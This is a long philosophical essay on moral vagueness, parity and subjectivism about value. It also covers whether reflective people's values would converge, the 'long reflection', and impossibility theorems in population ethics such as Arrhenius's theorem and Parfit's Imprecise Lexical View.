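The model also produces more relations than Chang's four. A person might prefer one option, prefer the other, be indifferent or have no settled attitude. At least one of these responses must be permissible, and any combination can be, which gives 15 possible relations. In one of them, the only permissible response is to have no settled attitude. Rabinowicz isn't sure that this ever happens, but suggests that it might when a parent has to choose which child to save.

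### Arguments for vagueness that do without the principle

Elson's case for the vagueness view starts from kinds of vagueness that almost everyone accepts. Suppose that a king, a merchant and a pauper each give £5 a month to charity. The king is stingy and the pauper is not. If the merchant is borderline rich, the merchant is also borderline stingy, so evaluative words such as "stingy" can be vague.

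Comparisons can then be vague because there is no exact rate of exchange, as in the toy model of the two futures. In Elson's everyday example, Katie has to choose between an expensive trip to see polar bears in Manitoba and a cheaper, duller one to the beaches of Florida, and nothing fixes how much money the extra excitement is worth.

On Elson's view, vagueness explains why we mostly find options incommensurate when each is better in some respect, and why such options are hardly ever exactly equal. Raz knew about vagueness but treated it as a separate source of the problem. Elson replies that if our standards do not fix how different merits weigh against each other, the exchange rate between those merits is already vague. If vagueness explains what Raz wanted to explain, we need some further reason to believe in hard incommensurateness. This is an argument from economy, and Elson accepts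 that it does not rule out the existence of both vague and hard incommensurateness.

Chang thinks that vagueness doesn't fully explain hard comparisons of value, because we can settle borderline cases by stipulation but can't settle hard comparisons that way. Suppose that Jack and Jill, who know all the relevant facts, have to sort people into "bald" and "not bald", and Herbert is a borderline case. If Jack calls Herbert bald and Jill doesn't, they have no real dispute, and each could have tossed a coin. But if they disagree about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, they seem to have a real disagreement that they could argue about.

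Constantinescu attributes the difference to how much the answer matters. In 1991 the British tax authorities went to court over whether Jaffa Cakes were cakes or biscuits, because chocolate-covered biscuits are subject to value added tax and cakes are not. The dispute felt substantial, even though Jaffa Cakes were no less of a borderline case than before. Elson doesn't think this can be the whole explanation, since nothing is at stake in Jack and Jill's sorting game.

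Elson's own reply is better. If Jack and Jill agree that Mozart and Michelangelo are incommensurate in creativity, Jack cannot coherently argue from creativity alone that Mozart belongs in the "more creative" pile, because if that argument worked, Mozart would be more creative. To make the comparison fairer, Elson imagines two admissions officers with one place left and two candidates, one with slightly better test scores and the other with more volunteering. In one version, the officers must admit the best candidate, which calls for a judgement of value. In another, they must admit the one with higher scores unless that candidate has done "substantially" fewer hours of volunteering, which is merely vague. In either case, officers who agree that the instruction doesn't settle whom to admit have to go beyond it to fill the place.

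Jack and Jill still seem to have something to argue about. This may be only because they do not yet agree that the case is open, and people who still think an answer exists have good reason to keep looking for it.

Broome later argues that incommensurate options can be closer to or further from being better. In the toy model, a future with one trillion modest lives is better than the small future at rates below 100 modest lives per excellent life, and a future with four trillion is better at rates below 400. Both cases are borderline, because the permissible rates run from 50 to 500. But the four-trillion future is better than the small future on every sharpening on which the one-trillion future is, and on others too, so it is natural to call it closer to being better. If both were hard incommensurate with the small future, both would be equally "not better", and the relation itself would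 not let us say that one was closer. Broome grants that defenders of hard incommensurateness could add degrees by some other means.

Degrees also help with a puzzle about sequences of choices. Suppose that Sartre's student can reach Britain fairly safely on Monday but decides to stay. By Tuesday only a more dangerous route is open, and the student takes it, though the safer one had been available. If the incommensurateness between staying and each route is hard, both choices were permissible, so it is difficult to say what went wrong. If it is soft, then on every sharpening either the safer route was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous route. So the student definitely made a wrong choice, though it may be indeterminate which one.

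Broome thinks this verdict is exactly right. But defenders of hard incommensurateness have replies. Chang holds that past choices can limit what people may choose later, and Rabinowicz holds that permissible preferences cannot run in a circle. Broome argues that anyone who appeals to circular preferences must also explain why they are wrong. But Elson, who shares Broome's general view, admits to having no convincing theory of such sequences of choices and does not claim a decisive advantage here. The puzzle therefore adds only a little to the case for vagueness, and economy is the better reason to prefer that view.

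### Whether the vagueness lies in language or in the world

Most philosophers think that "bald" is vague because of how we use the word. If "better" and "permissible" are vague for the same reason, moral indeterminacy looks like a shortcoming of language. Schoenfield argues that robust moral realists, who believe that moral properties are part of the deep structure of the world, cannot accept this.

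Schoenfield's test is that vagueness lies in the world if it would remain even if people knew everything and spoke a perfect language, with exactly the words needed to describe how things fundamentally are. Schoenfield then imagines a community called Liberal, whose members talk as we do but apply the word "permissible" slightly more freely. They say that Darryl may look away from his daughter for 50 seconds, and we say that he may not. The question is whether their sentence is true when they say it.

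If "permissible" means something slightly different in Liberal, then small changes in usage alter what the word refers to. A linguistic anthropologist could then settle a moral question with survey data, which realists should find unacceptable.

Suppose instead that the sentence is false, because "permissible" refers to the same thing in both communities. Then something other than everyday usage, such as a reference magnet, must fix the word's meaning. A magnet that picks out one precise property would leave no vagueness to explain. If several precise properties are tied, and a change in usage could break the tie, then usage would again settle moral questions. If even unanimous usage could not break it, Schoenfield doubts that any way of speaking would make the word precise, so the vagueness must come from the world.

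This is an argument by elimination, and it does not show that vagueness in the world makes sense, which many philosophers doubt. Someone who shares their doubts could use the same argument to reject robust realism or to deny that moral vagueness exists. The argument has no force for people who are not robust realists.

Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, thinks realists can avoid the problem with conceptual role semantics, the theory that a word gets its meaning from the inferences people make with it. When we conclude that an act is wrong, we blame whoever did it. On Sud's version of the theory, "wrong" refers to whichever property makes that inference most rational. This doesn't depend on which acts people call wrong, so Liberal's habits do not change what its moral words mean.

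Suppose that there are two precise properties, wrong-1 and wrong-2, and that cutting off a bystander's arm to save five people is wrong-1 but not wrong-2. It might be just as rational to blame people for acts that are wrong-1 as for acts that are wrong-2, or "blame" might be too vague to settle which is more rational. Either way, nothing settles which property "wrong" refers to. A change in usage cannot settle it, because usage does not help determine what the word refers to. So "wrong" is vague and its meaning is stable, even though both properties are precise.

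Schoenfield anticipated a reply of this kind. If moral properties are fundamental, a perfect language needs words for them, and those words would be vague in the same way. Sud answers that nobody needs to be able to speak a perfect language. It could be an artificial language with a separate name for each precise property, and nothing said in it would be indeterminate.

That is a good answer for anyone who believes in the precise properties. But Sud acknowledges that a realist must accept a huge number of them, with tiny differences between them, and either treat them all as fundamental or explain them by deeper moral properties that nobody has discovered. The reply also does not solve the practical problem, because someone who knows that the amputation is wrong-1 and not wrong-2 may know every moral fact about it and still not know whether to go ahead.

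### Whether more thought or a new definition could close the gap

On all of these accounts, reflection can show that a case is less open than it looked. Suppose that good arguments ruled out every rate above 90 in the toy model. The permissible range would shrink from 50–500 to 50–90, and a future with a trillion modest lives would be determinately better than the small one. If the vagueness view is right, though, there are eventually no more bad rates to rule out, and thinking longer would only make people surer that the case is borderline.

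For Raz, reflection ends when people see that the options are incomparable. On Rabinowicz's version of parity, two people who know everything could prefer different futures, and neither would have a reason to change their preference, since both preferences are permissible.

Chang thinks that people can also commit themselves to an option. If Sartre's student commits himself to his mother, he gains a new reason to stay, and staying may become the better choice for him. His commitment would create that reason, so he could not have found it beforehand by reflecting. Broome points out that some options may remain incommensurate even after a person has made every commitment they will make, and Chang accepts that people sometimes drift into a choice without committing to anything. Commitment also helps a group less, because its members may commit themselves to different futures.

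If Schoenfield is right that the vagueness lies in the world, a new and precise definition of "permissible" would only change what the word refers to, and permissibility itself would be as unsettled as before. On Sud's account, people could invent separate words for wrong-1 and wrong-2 and stop arguing about which acts are "wrong". They could also respond to the two kinds of act slightly differently, for instance by blaming one a little more severely. But the new words would not give anyone a reason to care more about one property than the other.

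On the vagueness view, people could agree on a sharpening of "better", such as a stipulation that one excellent life is worth 80 modest ones. A trillion modest lives would then be worth 12.5 billion excellent lives, so the vast future would be better than the small one, which has ten billion. If they stipulated 200 instead, the trillion would be worth only 5 billion, and the small future would be better. A fixed rate would make later decisions consistent with this one, but people who knew these results would be choosing a future when they chose the rate.

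## The view that the answer depends on the values one starts from

People who decide how many modest lives are worth one excellent life can base the decision on what they care about. Some philosophers think this is the only possible basis, because they deny that either future could be better independently of everyone's attitudes. They still think people can be wrong about what is valuable, because people can be wrong about what they would value if they thought properly. On this view, the vast future could be better relative to one person's values and the small future better relative to another's, without either person being mistaken.

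David Lewis gave the idea an influential form in *Dispositional theories of value*, a 1989 symposium paper (reprinted as Lewis 2009). He defined a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, which involve imagining the thing as fully as possible. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, so a smoker who wishes the craving would go away does not value smoking. He left open whether everyone would value the same things under ideal conditions. If people differed, "we" would cover only the speaker and people like the speaker in relevant ways.

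Joe Carlsmith calls the view idealizing subjectivism. He defines it as the claim that something is valuable relative to a person if and only if, *and because*, that person would favour it after some process of idealisation. The "because" distinguishes the view from realism. A realist can agree that ideal reasoners would value whatever is valuable, but thinks they would do so because they had noticed its value, whereas a subjectivist thinks it is valuable relative to them because they would value it.

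Much of the view's appeal comes from cases where people seem to be wrong about their own values. Someone who dotes on a puppy that is really a robot with no experiences has made a mistake of fact. Someone else buys a grand piano, but would have given the money to a malaria charity if they had vividly pictured the lives it could save. This person may already know all the facts, so calling the purchase a mistake requires us to trust what they would want in one state of mind over what they want in another. Carlsmith suspects that people accept the view because of cases like the puppy and then rely on it in much harder cases like the piano.

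David Enoch has raised a related objection. We trust a person with a good watch about the time because there is a correct time for the watch to match. Enoch asks why you should trust a better-informed version of yourself if there is no independent truth about value. A subjectivist can answer that people usually want things as they really are, not as they imagine them. This answer works well for the puppy example, but it does not explain why the piano buyer should defer to a more vivid imagination.

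### Reasons without agreement

Michael Smith, who later argued that all fully rational agents would converge, spoke at the same symposium and found the relativist version of this picture alarming. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he pointed out that someone who loves living in Leningrad does not think a Berliner who loves Berlin is mistaken. If caring about justice is like loving Leningrad, a just person can dislike someone who cares only for himself but has no grounds for disapproving of him. Dislikes are also easy to give up. Smith disliked people who grin constantly, but would readily have considered losing the dislike if someone had offered him a way to do it and a reason to. He concluded that moral disapproval makes sense only if reason requires moral concern. Lewis thought it would not help to call the disposition to value the right things part of "rationality".

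Smith later added two arguments that without convergence there could be no reasons for action at all. One was that people arguing about reasons would talk past each other, because each would mean only their own reasons. Sobel replies that two people can discuss what a third has reason to do. They are discussing what that person would want after deliberating properly, and there is a fact about this, just as there is a fact about what red wine does to the body.

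Smith's other argument was that each person's reasons would depend on desires they happened to start with, and that something so arbitrary cannot justify anything. Sobel's counterexample is that a preference for chocolate ice cream gives someone a reason to order chocolate, even though a rational person could easily lack that preference. Sobel sees nothing incoherent in the idea that all reasons are like this. Smith's position also has the odd consequence that someone who reflected flawlessly, then learned that others had done the same and ended up wanting something else, would have no reasons to do anything.

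Sobel is right that reasons can exist without agreement, but ice cream is an easy case because people can order different flavours. Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals helps to explain why other cases are harder. His dislike of spinach was a taste, because he was willing to eat it if he came to like it, while his opposition to being cruel was an ideal, because he opposed it even if he came to want to be cruel. Smith can accept that rational people have different tastes, since they might all agree that anyone who likes chocolate has reason to order it. But Sobel points out that full convergence would also require them to agree about which preferences are tastes and to share every ideal, including personal ones such as dressing fashionably. Someone who favours the small future probably holds that preference as an ideal, and so would not take a pill that made them love the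 vast future and then consider the problem solved.

### Which kind of reflection counts

The theory needs a way to tell proper reflection from brainwashing. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light around in complex patterns. He says the result is a bit like happiness, but that ordinary Joe couldn't understand it. Ordinary Joe would rather have a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or he may have become so alien that his opinions no longer matter to ordinary Joe.

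A subjectivist cannot say that the right procedure is the one that leads to the correct values, because on this theory the procedure is what makes values correct. Carlsmith considers three other ways to identify the right procedure and finds problems with all of them.

The first is a procedure that anyone should accept whatever their values, such as acquiring all the relevant information. But the outcome of even fully informed reflection can depend on the order in which a person learns things. If a novel containing no falsehoods turns most altruists who read it into egoists, reading it early could change how a person reacts to everything they learn afterwards. A person also can't learn from information alone how to weigh two things they want for their own sake. We could require the ideal reasoner to be calm and empathetic as well, but then we have to explain why calm reflection is better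 than heated reflection, and the explanation will draw on values.

The second is whichever procedure the person already favours. Many people have no settled view about which procedure to use, and telling them to decide by reflecting well is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system. Deferring to the favoured procedure would also make people infallible about how to reflect, but someone who learned that their favourite method would lead them to stop caring about their friends might reasonably doubt the method.

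The third is the procedure that the person would favour after idealised reflection. This is circular, and it excludes very little, because someone who brainwashed the person into caring only about paperclips could also make them approve of the brainwashing.

Adding more checks does not end the regress, because every check could contain a mistake that a further check would catch. If ten copies of you thinking for a thousand years would be good, a hundred copies thinking for a billion years seem better.

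Brian Tomasik reached a similar conclusion in *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing extreme suffering. Tomasik notes that for any moral view, one possible procedure for moral reflection is "adopt that view". Most people would allow an ideal reasoner to read philosophy and would forbid brain damage, but it is less clear whether they would allow psychedelic mushrooms or a moving sermon. Tomasik also suspects that people form moral views somewhat as they form sexual attractions, early and with lasting effect. If so, discussion is no more likely to produce agreement about morality than about which faces are beautiful. He acknowledges that his evidence for this is mostly anecdotal.

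One possible solution is to try many starting points and procedures and see which conclusions come up most often. Tomasik points out that the results depend on which minds are sampled. Among arbitrary possible minds, those that want more suffering might be about as common as those that want less. Among minds that evolved in social groups, those that want less would probably dominate, because norms against causing suffering help groups cooperate. Choosing which minds to include therefore also requires a value judgment.

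In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed basing the aims of a powerful AI on what humanity would want if people knew more and were closer to the people they wished to be. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Yudkowsky accepted that there might be several satisfactory endpoints and did not mind which one the process reached, as long as it was "a Nice Place to Live". This attitude is sensible if everyone finds every endpoint acceptable, but it is less helpful to people who disagree about whether the vast future would be a nice place to live.

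### When a person has several ideal selves

Perhaps none of this matters much in practice. Carlsmith suggests that a person's possible ideal selves could disagree about a lot and still agree that spending one's life eating bricks would be a mistake. We can treat each acceptable way of idealising a person as a sharpening, meaning one way of making "what this person should value" precise. If someone's ideal selves accept the toy model's range of exchange rates, they disagree about a trillion modest lives but agree about the model's two clear cases.

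This version has an advantage over treating "better" like "kitten", because the range comes from what a person cares about, not from how people use a word. But "acceptable" is now vague, so people who disagree about whether galaxy Joe counts will draw the range differently.

Carlsmith responds that people have to create some of their values instead of discovering them. When a friend was distressed that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to listen to such a self, because facts about what we would become do not bind us. This gives up much of the theory's appeal, since the theory was supposed to provide a standard that people's choices could fail to meet. Carlsmith admits that he can't fully explain how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary, but he thinks it differs from picking between identical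 options because the person choosing isn't indifferent.

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, prefers to say that morality is underdetermined. He expects careful reasoners to agree on parts of ethics, such as the importance of respecting other people's interests, but not on what to live for or how to compare populations. One correspondent objected that we should expect this pattern if people are halfway to full agreement and have settled the oldest questions first. Gloor replied that we should also expect it if the newer questions have no answer. Both are right, so the pattern doesn't favour either explanation.

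Some people argue that we should defer to reflection whether or not ideal reasoners would converge. They reason that if there is convergence, people who stick to their present convictions risk missing the answer, and if there isn't, people lose nothing by deferring. Gloor thinks this is wrong for people who already have firm convictions. Without convergence, someone who cares deeply about preventing suffering could give up that goal for the fairly arbitrary result of a procedure they barely understand. Deferring is more attractive to people who are unsure what they want.

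### Why present agreement may not last

Subjectivism would matter less for the two futures if everyone's reflection led to the same moral view. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in their essay for Forethought that such convergence is unlikely. They ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it. The question still makes sense if no view is objectively correct. MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Better Futures* that an antirealist can read "correct" as "what I would prefer after ideal reflection".

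People around the world already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. But these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without agreeing on what is good for its own sake. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. With much more powerful technology, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people have almost no preferences, which the second could regard as a disaster. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine each side listing the improvements it wants in order of priority. The lists match at the top, but eventually one side's best future rules out the other's.

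Moral progress may be weaker evidence than it seems, because people today learned their values from the same history they are judging. Over the past few centuries many societies have abolished slavery, extended rights to women and adopted democracy, and it would be surprising if people who grew up with the resulting values did not see these changes as improvements. MacAskill illustrates this with an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends standing along a beach at sunset each see a line of light on the water pointing straight at them.

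The trend could also have causes unrelated to finding the truth. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be far more authoritarian. Industrial economies may reward liberal attitudes, in which case a change in the economy could reverse them. It isn't even clear that values are converging. MacAskill cites, with some caution, a 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev that found a growing gap over 40 years between Western countries and the rest of the world on matters such as divorce and homosexuality.

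Whether there has been progress also depends on who is judging. Forethought estimates that the US would now have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. Someone who favours a future with a vast population might count the smaller population as an enormous loss. Much of the progress that almost everyone accepts came about because mistreated groups protested, organised and argued for themselves. People who will never exist cannot do that, and neither can the roughly 200 million chickens that humans slaughter every day.

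These points weaken the case for expecting convergence, but they don't show that values will diverge. Several of them also apply to any belief with a history, including beliefs in physics, which converges even though physicists learn their theories from their teachers.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to help people reflect far more than they can today. Each person might run billions of simulated reflections with different starting points and methods. This would remove many factual disagreements and logical errors. But correcting people's errors would not give them the same starting values, and people may choose advisers as politicians do, to help carry out a programme rather than question it. Others may not want to follow the advice. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that they would see no special reason to favour their partner over a stranger after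 centuries of reflection, and buy the present anyway.

Greater wealth might make people more altruistic. Suppose a person values *x* spent on themselves and *y* spent on others at f(*x*) + *y*, where each extra unit of *x* adds less value than the one before. Once an extra unit of *x* adds less than one unit of value, the person spends everything further on others. But the same argument applies to any goal whose value grows steadily with resources, including owning more galaxies than a rival. Billionaires are already rich enough to provide a rough test, and Forethought estimates that they give away about 6 per cent of their investment income each year.

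### Reflection as a random walk

MacAskill gives a mathematical version of the image of two walkers who are close together after ten metres and far apart after a hundred miles. He treats moral views as points on a plane and reflection as Brownian motion, the random movement of a speck of dust in water. Everyone starts at the same point and moves independently of everyone else. The expected distance between a view and its starting point grows with the square root of time. The expected distance between two views also grows with the square root of time, but is √2 times as large.

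The factor arises because both views move. Suppose that after time *t* each view has moved a random amount along each of the two axes, with variance *t*. The difference between two independent views then has variance 2*t* on each axis, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of a single view. The expected distance is about 1.25√*t* between a view and its starting point, and about 1.77√*t* between the two views.

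Random walkers separate much more slowly than the walkers' analogy suggests. A hundred miles is about 16,000 times as far as ten metres, so people walking in straight lines would be about 16,000 times as far apart. Random walkers who took 16,000 times as many steps would be only about 127 times as far apart.

Like the walkers' analogy, the model assumes that nothing pulls the views together. Suppose instead that each view loses about 1 per cent of its distance from some shared point in every unit of time, while still moving at random:

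| Time spent reflecting | Expected gap with no pull | Expected gap with a weak pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 11.7 |
| 10,000 | 177 | 12.5 |

With no pull, the gap grows without limit, but even a weak pull eventually stops it growing. The two cases are almost identical in the first row. So if humanity has only just started to reflect, as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe, the present level of agreement is poor evidence for or against a shared destination.

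Another assumption in the model that exaggerates divergence is that people reflect independently. In reality, they read the same books and argue with each other. If the random movements of two views had a correlation of 0.75, the gap with no pull would be half as large. But the model's plane has only two dimensions, and views that can differ in many more ways have more room to drift apart.

### Whether some experiences reveal their own value

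Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that shared human nature would be enough to lead people to the same values. Two people who both became classical utilitarians, wanting as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which brains or computers produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. Forethought compares relying on shared human preferences to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. MacAskill also thinks it likely that most kinds of experience produce less than half as much value as the best kinds from the same resources, so even a near miss could lose much of the possible value.

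A stronger pull might come from experience. Perhaps goodness is a property of some experiences, and having such an experience puts a person in direct contact with it. Someone in bliss would then tend to believe bliss is good, much as someone looking at a ripe tomato tends to believe it is red. Since this would not depend on a person's upbringing or even species, humans, aliens and AIs could start with very different values and still be drawn to the same ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the idea has some merit but aren't confident in it.

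This is the best reason to expect a pull, but it has several weaknesses. Powerful experiences can change people's values without teaching them anything. Carlsmith imagines a machine that produces intense bliss and convinces everyone who uses it that nothing else matters as much. Its users may have learned how good bliss is, or they may have become addicted, and their conviction would feel the same either way. Wanting an experience also doesn't make it good. Drug addicts crave experiences they don't value, and researchers have made mice strongly desire painful stimuli.

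It is also unclear what common property good experiences would reveal. Derek Parfit compared the pleasures of quenching a great thirst, listening to music, solving a problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy, and found no distinctive quality they all share. A defender could say that they all attract the person who has them, but people also value experiences they find unpleasant, such as gruelling exercise.

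Even if people could tell from each good experience exactly how good it was, that alone would not settle the choice between the two futures. Someone who lived one of the modest lives and one of the excellent ones could learn how good each is for the person living it. They would still have to decide whether enough modest lives could make up for the loss of the excellent ones, and nobody experiences a trillion separate lives added together.

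### The long reflection

Some people who take these problems seriously propose a "long reflection", in which humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero. It would then put off irreversible decisions, such as settling other star systems, while it worked out what to aim for. MacAskill has imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, a short delay for a civilisation that might last billions. People would also experiment with different societies, and migration between them would give some evidence of which were better to live in. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of what he calls viatopia, a state of society that can guide itself towards near-best outcomes without knowing in advance what they are. Forethought published an essay by him on the subject in January 2026.

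Critics doubt that people would reason well under those conditions. War and commerce are harsh, but groups that badly misunderstand the world tend to fail at them. If a society removed those pressures and stopped growing, ideas might spread because they were catchy or flattered the people who held them. In an economy that no longer grows, one person can gain only at another's expense, which gives everyone a motive to invent moral arguments for a larger share. These critics would rather people reflect while the economy grows and they settle space. People would then have to keep dealing with practical problems as they reflected, but growth and settlement could also close off some of the options they were still considering.

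Migration is an imperfect guide too. A society could attract many migrants by living off its neighbours, or by having no children and relying on other societies to raise the next generation. MacAskill also wants to stop any one culture from becoming powerful enough to conquer the rest, possibly by limiting each country's population. Such a limit might force the most attractive countries to turn people away, so migration would no longer show where people wanted to live.

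Gloor raises a problem that would remain even if the institutions worked well. Many people become committed altruists because they feel desperate about the state of the world. A long reflection would have few emergencies, so people might form different values, and it isn't obvious whether those values would be better or worse. The designers would therefore have to decide which influences on people's values to preserve before they had the results of the reflection.

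The case for waiting is strongest if something pulls reflective people's views together. In the random-walk model with no pull, 10,000 years of independent thought would leave their views ten times further apart than a hundred years would. They would have corrected many errors of fact and logic, but they might find it harder to agree on a future than they do now.

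## Whether population ethics has a determinate answer

The choice between the small future and the vast one is a version of the best-known problem in population ethics, which studies how to compare populations that differ in size and in how well people live. One natural approach, total utilitarianism, is to add up everyone's welfare, meaning how good each life is for the person living it, and prefer the larger total. Parfit called one implication of this view the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius (2011) states it in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* as the claim that for any population in which everyone has the same very high welfare, there is a better one in which everyone's welfare is positive but very low.

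Taking the average instead avoids that result but leads to another. Suppose a million people have welfare of 100. Adding a thousand people in misery, at −50, lowers the average to about 99.9. Adding another million people with very good lives, at 90, lowers it to 95. So average utilitarianism implies that it would be better to add the miserable people.

### An impossibility theorem

Perhaps a cleverer theory could avoid all such results. Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations satisfies all five of these conditions, other things being equal:

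- *Egalitarian dominance.* If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better.
- *Non-elitism.* A slight loss to one well-off person is worth accepting if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
- *General non-extreme priority.* A slight loss to one person, however badly off, is worth accepting if it turns enough barely good lives into excellent ones.
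- *Weak non-sadism.* There is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of good lives instead would be at least as good.
- *Weak quality addition.* There is some number of terrible lives such that adding enough excellent lives to a population is at least as good as adding those terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

Other theorems require a theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but some philosophers accept that conclusion. Arrhenius therefore used the last condition, which is harder to give up. Total utilitarianism violates this condition. Ten billion lives at 100 have a total welfare of 1,000 billion, while a billion people in agony at −100 and 1,200 billion lives at 1 have a total of 1,100 billion, so total utilitarianism ranks the population with the agony higher.

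The proof runs roughly as follows, where lives at welfare levels 1, 2 and 3 are all barely good:

1. By the priority condition, some extra excellent lives can make up for the terrible lives in the last condition. So for any population, adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding any number of barely good ones.
2. Take the bad lives from weak non-sadism, and suppose there are k of them. Put them together with r excellent lives, where r is large enough that, by the priority condition, the mixture is at least as good as k + r lives at level 3.
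3. Add n more excellent lives. By step 1, if n is large enough, this is at least as good as adding any number, p, of lives at level 3 instead. So the result is at least as good as k + r + p lives at level 3.
4. Now replace the bad lives with N lives at level 1, which makes things no worse. Then lower the excellent lives to level 2 in small steps while raising the others to level 2. By non-elitism, this makes things no worse if N is large enough. So r + n + N lives at level 2 are at least as good as k + r + p lives at level 3.
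5. Choose p so that these two populations are the same size. Then lives at level 2 are at least as good as the same number at level 3, which contradicts egalitarian dominance.

Arrhenius's impossibility theorem does not assume that every two populations can be compared, so denying that assumption is not enough to avoid the result. Four of the five conditions require one population to be at least as good as another, and the other requires it to be better. Anyone who calls those populations incomparable, or on a par, therefore rejects a condition.

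The theorem also allows population ethics to have a complete and exact answer, because one of the five conditions may be false, as total utilitarians believe the last one is.

### Whether welfare comes in small steps

The proof assumes that a finite number of slight losses can take people from excellent lives to barely good ones. Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, explains why this assumption is open to doubt. In an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, an angel offers a soul the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster that feels only mild pleasure. Haydn will die at seventy-seven, but the oyster can live as long as the soul likes. Each extra day seems to make the oyster's life slightly better, yet many people think no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

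A theory called Lexical Totalism captures this by giving each life two scores, one for higher goods such as love and autonomy and one for lower goods such as bodily pleasure. The life with more higher goods is always better, and lower goods only break ties. The theory compares populations in the same way, using the total of each score. If slight losses can only be losses of lower goods, no series of them leads from Haydn's life to the oyster's. The proof then fails, and the theory satisfies all five conditions.

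But love and autonomy seem to come in degrees, and someone can enjoy them for a longer or shorter time. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, describes a life of a hundred years of intense pleasure followed by one neutral minute, and another of one minute of that pleasure followed by a hundred neutral years. The two lives differ by about three trillion milliseconds of pleasure, and losing one millisecond is surely a slight loss. This example assumes that welfare depends on pleasure, which many people deny. Defenders of higher goods can also say that what matters is whether a life is meaningful at all, or whether it combines several goods that are worth much less separately.

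Thornley shows that the dispute matters less than it seems to, because nobody is ever certain which population a choice will produce. His argument replaces the slight loss with a slight increase in one person's risk of a large loss, perhaps as small as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If a coin had that chance of landing heads and someone had flipped it a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of at least one head would be below 1 in 10⁷³. It is hard to deny that a large enough benefit to enough other people could justify such an increase. But 10¹⁰⁰ of these increases add up to a certain loss. If each one is worth accepting, and "at least as good as" is transitive, then the whole series is worth accepting too, which brings back Arrhenius's contradiction.

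Lexical Totalists must therefore reject one of the risky trade-offs. If they rank gambles by the expected amount of higher goods, they must refuse even a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ risk to one person's autonomy, however much bodily pleasure others would gain. This is hard to accept, because almost anything anyone does carries a greater risk.

### Impossibility theorems as sorites arguments

Long chains of small steps should also arouse suspicion because vague words produce false conclusions in the same way. Thomas develops this idea in the chapter "Vague Spectra", which starts with a simpler argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. If we lower everyone's welfare slightly in a population of blissful lives and add a great many people at the new level, the result seems better. After enough repetitions, everyone's life is barely worth living.

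Thomas restates the argument in terms of welfare levels. Call a level "high enough" if sufficiently many lives at that level would be better than the original blissful population:

1. The level just below bliss is high enough.
2. If one level is high enough, so is the level slightly below it.
3. So a level at which life is barely worth living is high enough.

This argument has the same form as the one about the fertilised cell, in which no single millisecond seemed to change the cell's moral status. If the second premise fails in the same way, at least one instance of it is false, but no particular instance is determinately false. That would explain why the premise is so tempting. Thomas thinks this gives vagueness an advantage over parity. A view on which some larger population is merely on a par with the one before it denies the premise outright and does not explain why the larger population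 seems *better*.

A toy model shows how this could work. Lives count as satisfactory if their welfare is at or above a vague threshold, which could fall anywhere between 10 and 100. The better of two populations is the one with more satisfactory lives, and total welfare breaks ties. Blissful lives have a welfare of 101 and drab ones a welfare of 1, so the Repugnant Conclusion is false on every sharpening. As welfare falls from 100 to 10 in steps of one, the second premise fails only at the step that crosses the threshold. The premise therefore holds at any given step on at least 89/90 of the sharpenings, even though on every sharpening it fails at one of the ninety steps.

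Parfit had dismissed the comparison with sorites arguments because each step in a sorites argument supposedly makes no difference, whereas each step in his own argument makes things better. Larry Temkin objected that moving through better and better populations to a worse one would be like moving through taller and taller people to someone who is not tall. Thomas replies that the welfare level is what changes steadily, falling at every step as height does in the standard paradox. Insisting that every new population is better assumes the premise that vagueness puts in doubt.

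The same treatment applies to non-elitism, which fails in the model only when a slight loss takes someone across the threshold. Thomas offers two alternatives to reading this as favouritism towards the well-off. Perhaps crossing the threshold makes a large difference to that person's life, in which case the loss was not slight. Or perhaps a world is better for containing satisfactory lives, whoever lives them.

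I think "most" of the persuasive force here depends on already rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion.

The proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² has the same step-by-step form, and nobody blames vagueness for its result, because the result is not absurd. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion can likewise treat the chain of populations as a proof. Thomas accepts this point, and offers the diagnosis of vagueness to people who find the conclusion unbelievable.

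### Parfit's imprecise lexical view

In his last work on the subject, Parfit defended what he called the Imprecise Lexical View, which is close to the toy model. He claimed that every life worth living adds value, and that this value does not diminish as the number of lives grows. He also claimed that many high-quality lives would be better than any number of lives of much lower quality. He thought that comparisons between populations are often imprecise, which is meant to make these claims easier to accept together.

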